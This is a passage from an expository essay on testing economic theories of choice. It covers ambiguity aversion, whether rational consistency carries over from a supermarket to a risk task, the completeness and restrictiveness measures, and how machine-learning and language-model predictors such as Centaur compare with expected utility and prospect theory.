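| Second choice | Red or yellow | Black or yellow |

Many people bet on red in the first choice and on black or yellow in the second. The first choice implies that they think red is more likely than black. In the second, yellow wins under both options, so their choice implies that they think black is more likely than red. No set of probabilities fits both choices. In each case, they choose the bet with a known chance of winning, one third in the first choice and two thirds in the second. Economists call this ambiguity aversion.

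In *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), Dembo, Kariv and colleagues applied their tests to an experiment published by David Ahn and others in 2014. Its 154 participants faced the same kind of budgets as the students, but knew only that one of the three events had a probability of one third and that the other two shared the remaining two thirds in unknown proportions. The table gives the share of people who scored above 0.95 in each experiment.

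| Standard | Known odds | Partly unknown odds |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with equal probabilities | 16.1% | 14.3% |
| Dominance with equal probabilities | 28.0% | 22.1% |
| Dominance with probabilities that may shift | – | 38.3% |

People's choices fitted expected utility about as well when some of the odds were unknown as when they knew them all, and the two sets of expected utility scores did not differ significantly. Assuming that people thought one of the uncertain events was more likely than the other barely improved the fit over assuming equal probabilities.

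The last row of the table shows why the rival theories have more room to improve on expected utility here. That row allows for people acting as if the split of the remaining two thirds changed from one choice to the next. For 80 of the 154 participants, allowing for this closed more than half the gap between their expected utility score and a perfect one.

A looser standard always fits at least as well, so part of the improvement could be automatic. To check, the researchers simulated people who chose at random but had the same dominance scores as the real participants when probabilities were assumed equal. Letting the probabilities shift improved the fit more for the real participants than for the simulated ones, which suggests that many of the real participants were avoiding unknown odds.

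The researchers also tested a simple model of this caution. Here u is the utility of money, and a person's overall utility is:

(2/3) × α × u(lower uncertain payoff) + (1/3) × u(known-odds payoff) + (2/3) × (1 − α) × u(higher uncertain payoff)

If α is 1/2, she gives all three events equal weight and maximises expected utility. If α is 0.6, she gives a weight of 0.40 to whichever uncertain event pays less and 0.27 to the one that pays more. If she rearranges her portfolio so that the other event pays less, that event gets the larger weight. The cautious person with two utility functions behaves similarly in Allais's choices, but she is unsure about the value of money rather than the odds.

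The best-fitting α was slightly above 1/2 for the typical participant and below 0.65 for nearly everyone, so their caution was mild. The model scored higher than the dominance standard with equal probabilities for 43 per cent of people and lower for 45 per cent. Using whichever scored higher for each person raised the share scoring above 0.9 from 29 per cent under expected utility to 50 per cent. Avoiding unknown odds therefore seems to be a goal for some people, but no single departure from expected utility describes everyone.

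### The same people in the supermarket

If consistency were a general skill, people who invest consistently should also shop consistently. Chen and colleagues tested this using two years of monthly meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. The customers also made 22 decisions in a risk task, dividing tokens between two accounts that were equally likely to be the one that paid out.

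The average consistency scores were almost identical, at 0.946 in the supermarket and 0.941 in the risk task. But a customer's score in one did not predict their score in the other. The result was the same with three other measures of consistency. In a second experiment, 302 customers did the risk task, a giving task like Andreoni and Miller's, and a task in which they divided a budget between ham and tomatoes.

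| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Supermarket and risk task | About 0 |
| Risk and giving tasks | 0.41 |
| Risk and food tasks | 0.31 |
| Giving and food tasks | 0.25 |
| Supermarket, different pairs of years | 0.11 to 0.19 |
| Supermarket, different types of food | −0.05 to 0.17 |

Noise in the supermarket data may explain part of the missing correlation. Chen and colleagues shuffled each person's spending patterns between budgets and checked whether the real choices were clearly more consistent than the shuffled ones. This was true for 77 per cent of people in the risk task, but only 23 per cent in the supermarket. The researchers also had to construct the supermarket budgets from monthly totals and average prices, and customers probably don't think of their shopping as a monthly choice between meat and vegetables.

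I doubt that noise is the whole explanation. Suppose a single general skill produced both the correlation of about 0.15 between different years in the supermarket and the correlation of about 0.3 between tasks in the experiment. We would then expect a correlation of roughly 0.2 (the square root of 0.15 × 0.3) between the supermarket and the risk task, which should have been easy to detect in a sample of 1,055 people. Much of what makes a person consistent in one setting therefore seems specific to that setting.

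People who shopped more often were more consistent in the supermarket but not in the risk task. In the experiment, some people may have relied on habits that suited the on-screen format. When the two prices were similar, 45 per cent of those who chose near the middle of the range in the risk task also did so in the giving task, compared with 20 per cent of the others. So the correlation between these tasks may partly reflect a shared rule of thumb rather than a shared ability to pursue goals.

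Chen and colleagues also looked for changes in taste. They combined each customer's purchases from two seasons and checked whether the mixture was less consistent than expected from a random split of the same purchases. It was less consistent when they combined spring with autumn and spring with winter. They found similar differences between mealtimes and other hours, and between discounted and full-price purchases. The differences were small, but researchers could use a method like this to test for changes of goal in other settings if they decide in advance which occasions to compare.

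These findings give modest support to judging rationality one domain at a time, as Soklakov proposes. A person who shops erratically may still invest sensibly. But a single domain can involve several goals. Even a choice between ham and tomatoes can involve taste, health and thrift. Comparing consistency scores also doesn't show whether a person's choices in different domains make sense together.

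### How much there is to predict

All of these tests show whether a theory can fit choices after the fact. Prediction is harder to judge, partly because nobody can predict people perfectly. In a Zurich experiment from 2003, 179 people said what guaranteed sum they would accept in place of a 95 per cent chance of 20 Swiss francs. Their answers ranged from 1 to 20 francs and averaged 15.16. A theory whose only input is the gamble has to make the same prediction for everyone, so it will be wrong about most of them.

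Drew Fudenberg and three co-authors therefore proposed a measure called completeness, which *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) applies to gambles of this kind. It compares a theory's errors on new data with those of a simple baseline and of the best possible prediction from the same information:

completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error)

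Suppose the baseline has an error of 100, the theory 40 and the best possible prediction 20. The theory removes 60 of the 80 points of error that could be removed, so its completeness is 75 per cent.

Expected utility predicted people's valuations better than the average payoff did, and prospect theory predicted them better still. The 20-franc gamble shows why. Suppose utility is the amount of money raised to some power, as these tests usually assume. To value the gamble at 15.16 francs, an expected utility maximiser would need a power of about 0.19. That would make her so cautious that she would pay practically nothing for a 5 per cent chance of 20 francs, which is worth 1 franc on average. Prospect theory can explain the first valuation by treating a 95 per cent chance as if it were 76 per cent, and it can still overweight small chances.

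Prospect theory does not always have this advantage. Keaton Ellis, Shachar Kariv and Erkut Ozbay calculated completeness for each of the students who had divided budgets between three securities. Dembo and colleagues report that expected utility averaged 85.1 per cent and its rivals 85.2 per cent. One likely reason prospect theory gained so little here is that the three events were equally likely, so there were no very large or very small probabilities for the students to distort. Its extra flexibility seems to help more with gambles at extreme odds than with these investments, where it added little.

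### What a theory rules out

A theory can predict well because it is right or because its formula is flexible enough to fit almost anything. To tell these cases apart, Fudenberg, Wayne Gao and Annie Liang proposed a second measure, restrictiveness. They invent many patterns of behaviour that meet a few basic conditions, such as respect for dominance, and measure how closely the theory can fit each one. Restrictiveness is the theory's average error on the invented patterns, divided by the baseline's. A theory that can fit all of them scores 0, and one that does no better than the baseline scores 1.

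*How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) reports a restrictiveness of 0.50 for prospect theory on gambles with three possible outcomes, about one and a half times its score on gambles with two. Because the theory is less restrictive for the two-outcome gambles, its success with them is less impressive than it looks. The students' investments show a similar difference. Expected utility scored 0.48 with three securities and 0.19 with two, and its rivals scored 0.48 and 0.17.

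Kalai and colleagues identified the problem that enough rankings can explain any choices, and the measure makes this problem a matter of degree. Multiple rationality could score reasonably well only with a limited number of goals and a rule for when each one applies.

Economists also have views about which numbers to put into a formula. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) treats these views as part of the theory. Einsiedler drew each formula's numbers from the range that earlier studies support, rather than fitting them to the Zurich data, and used them to predict people's valuations.

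| Theory | Share of its fitted completeness that remains |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 85% |
| Prospect theory | 66% |
| Disappointment aversion | 3% |

Disappointment aversion gives more weight than expected utility does to outcomes below a gamble's certainty equivalent. Almost all of its apparent success came from fitting its parameters to the data. Expected utility's apparent success fell the least without such fitting, but it was smaller to begin with, and prospect theory still predicted best. The theories' formulas alone ruled out little conceivable behaviour. Most of the restrictions came from limiting the parameters to values that economists consider plausible.

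Predicting individuals was harder. For a single participant, expected utility did worse than a method that used no information about that person. Participants also varied more in their valuations than any mixture of expected utility maximisers could. The theory may therefore be a poor guide for a bank that wants to predict what a particular customer will buy, even if it describes the average customer fairly well.

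### Rivals learned from data

Machine learning can also look for patterns in people's choices without starting from a theory. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022), two standard machine-learning methods slightly outperformed expected utility and prospect theory for most groups when the new data came from the same group of people. But when data from some groups was used to predict choices in others, the machine-learning methods had a wider range of likely errors than the two theories, and their worst errors were considerably larger.

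This difference seems to come more from differences in the gambles than from differences in the people. When every group had faced the same gambles, all the methods transferred about equally well. An economic theory links a person's value for one gamble to her value for another, so it can be used to predict how she will value a gamble that nobody in the data has faced. A flexible method's prediction for such a gamble depends on whatever similar gambles are in the data.

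In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues published people's choices between nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles, far more than earlier experiments had used. They trained neural networks to predict these choices, requiring some networks to follow particular theories. Networks that could distort probabilities, as prospect theory allows, predicted better than those that had to maximise expected utility. With enough data, networks not bound by either theory did better still.

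The researchers' best interpretable model combined several utility functions and several ways of weighting probabilities, in proportions that depended on the gambles on offer. This mixture slightly resembles several goals jointly influencing a choice, but it could also arise because people use different shortcuts for simple and complicated gambles.

In 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues trained a general language model on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models did in almost every experiment.

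Critics accept that Centaur predicts well but doubt that it works as people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could repeat a string of 256 digits, while most people can repeat about seven. Other researchers found that it still predicted choices well after they removed the task description. This suggests that it relies partly on patterns in people's successive answers, from which we would learn little about what people want.

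Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, measured how much such methods rule out. They gave a language model a sample of people's valuations of gambles and asked it to predict others, either directly or by writing and running its own code. The two approaches had almost the same completeness, but the code-writing approach could fit many more of the invented patterns, so its success on the real data is weaker evidence that it had found something distinctive about people. A version of prospect theory with two adjustable numbers predicted nearly as well as either approach and ruled out considerably more.

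A model that predicts accurately may still not help with its user's question. Fudenberg and colleagues also compared models of how shoppers choose between products. On simulated markets, the more elaborate economic models fitted each product's share of sales better than the simplest one, but they were no better at predicting how sales would respond to a price change. A shop deciding what to charge needs to know that response, so a model that fits last year's sales well may not help it.
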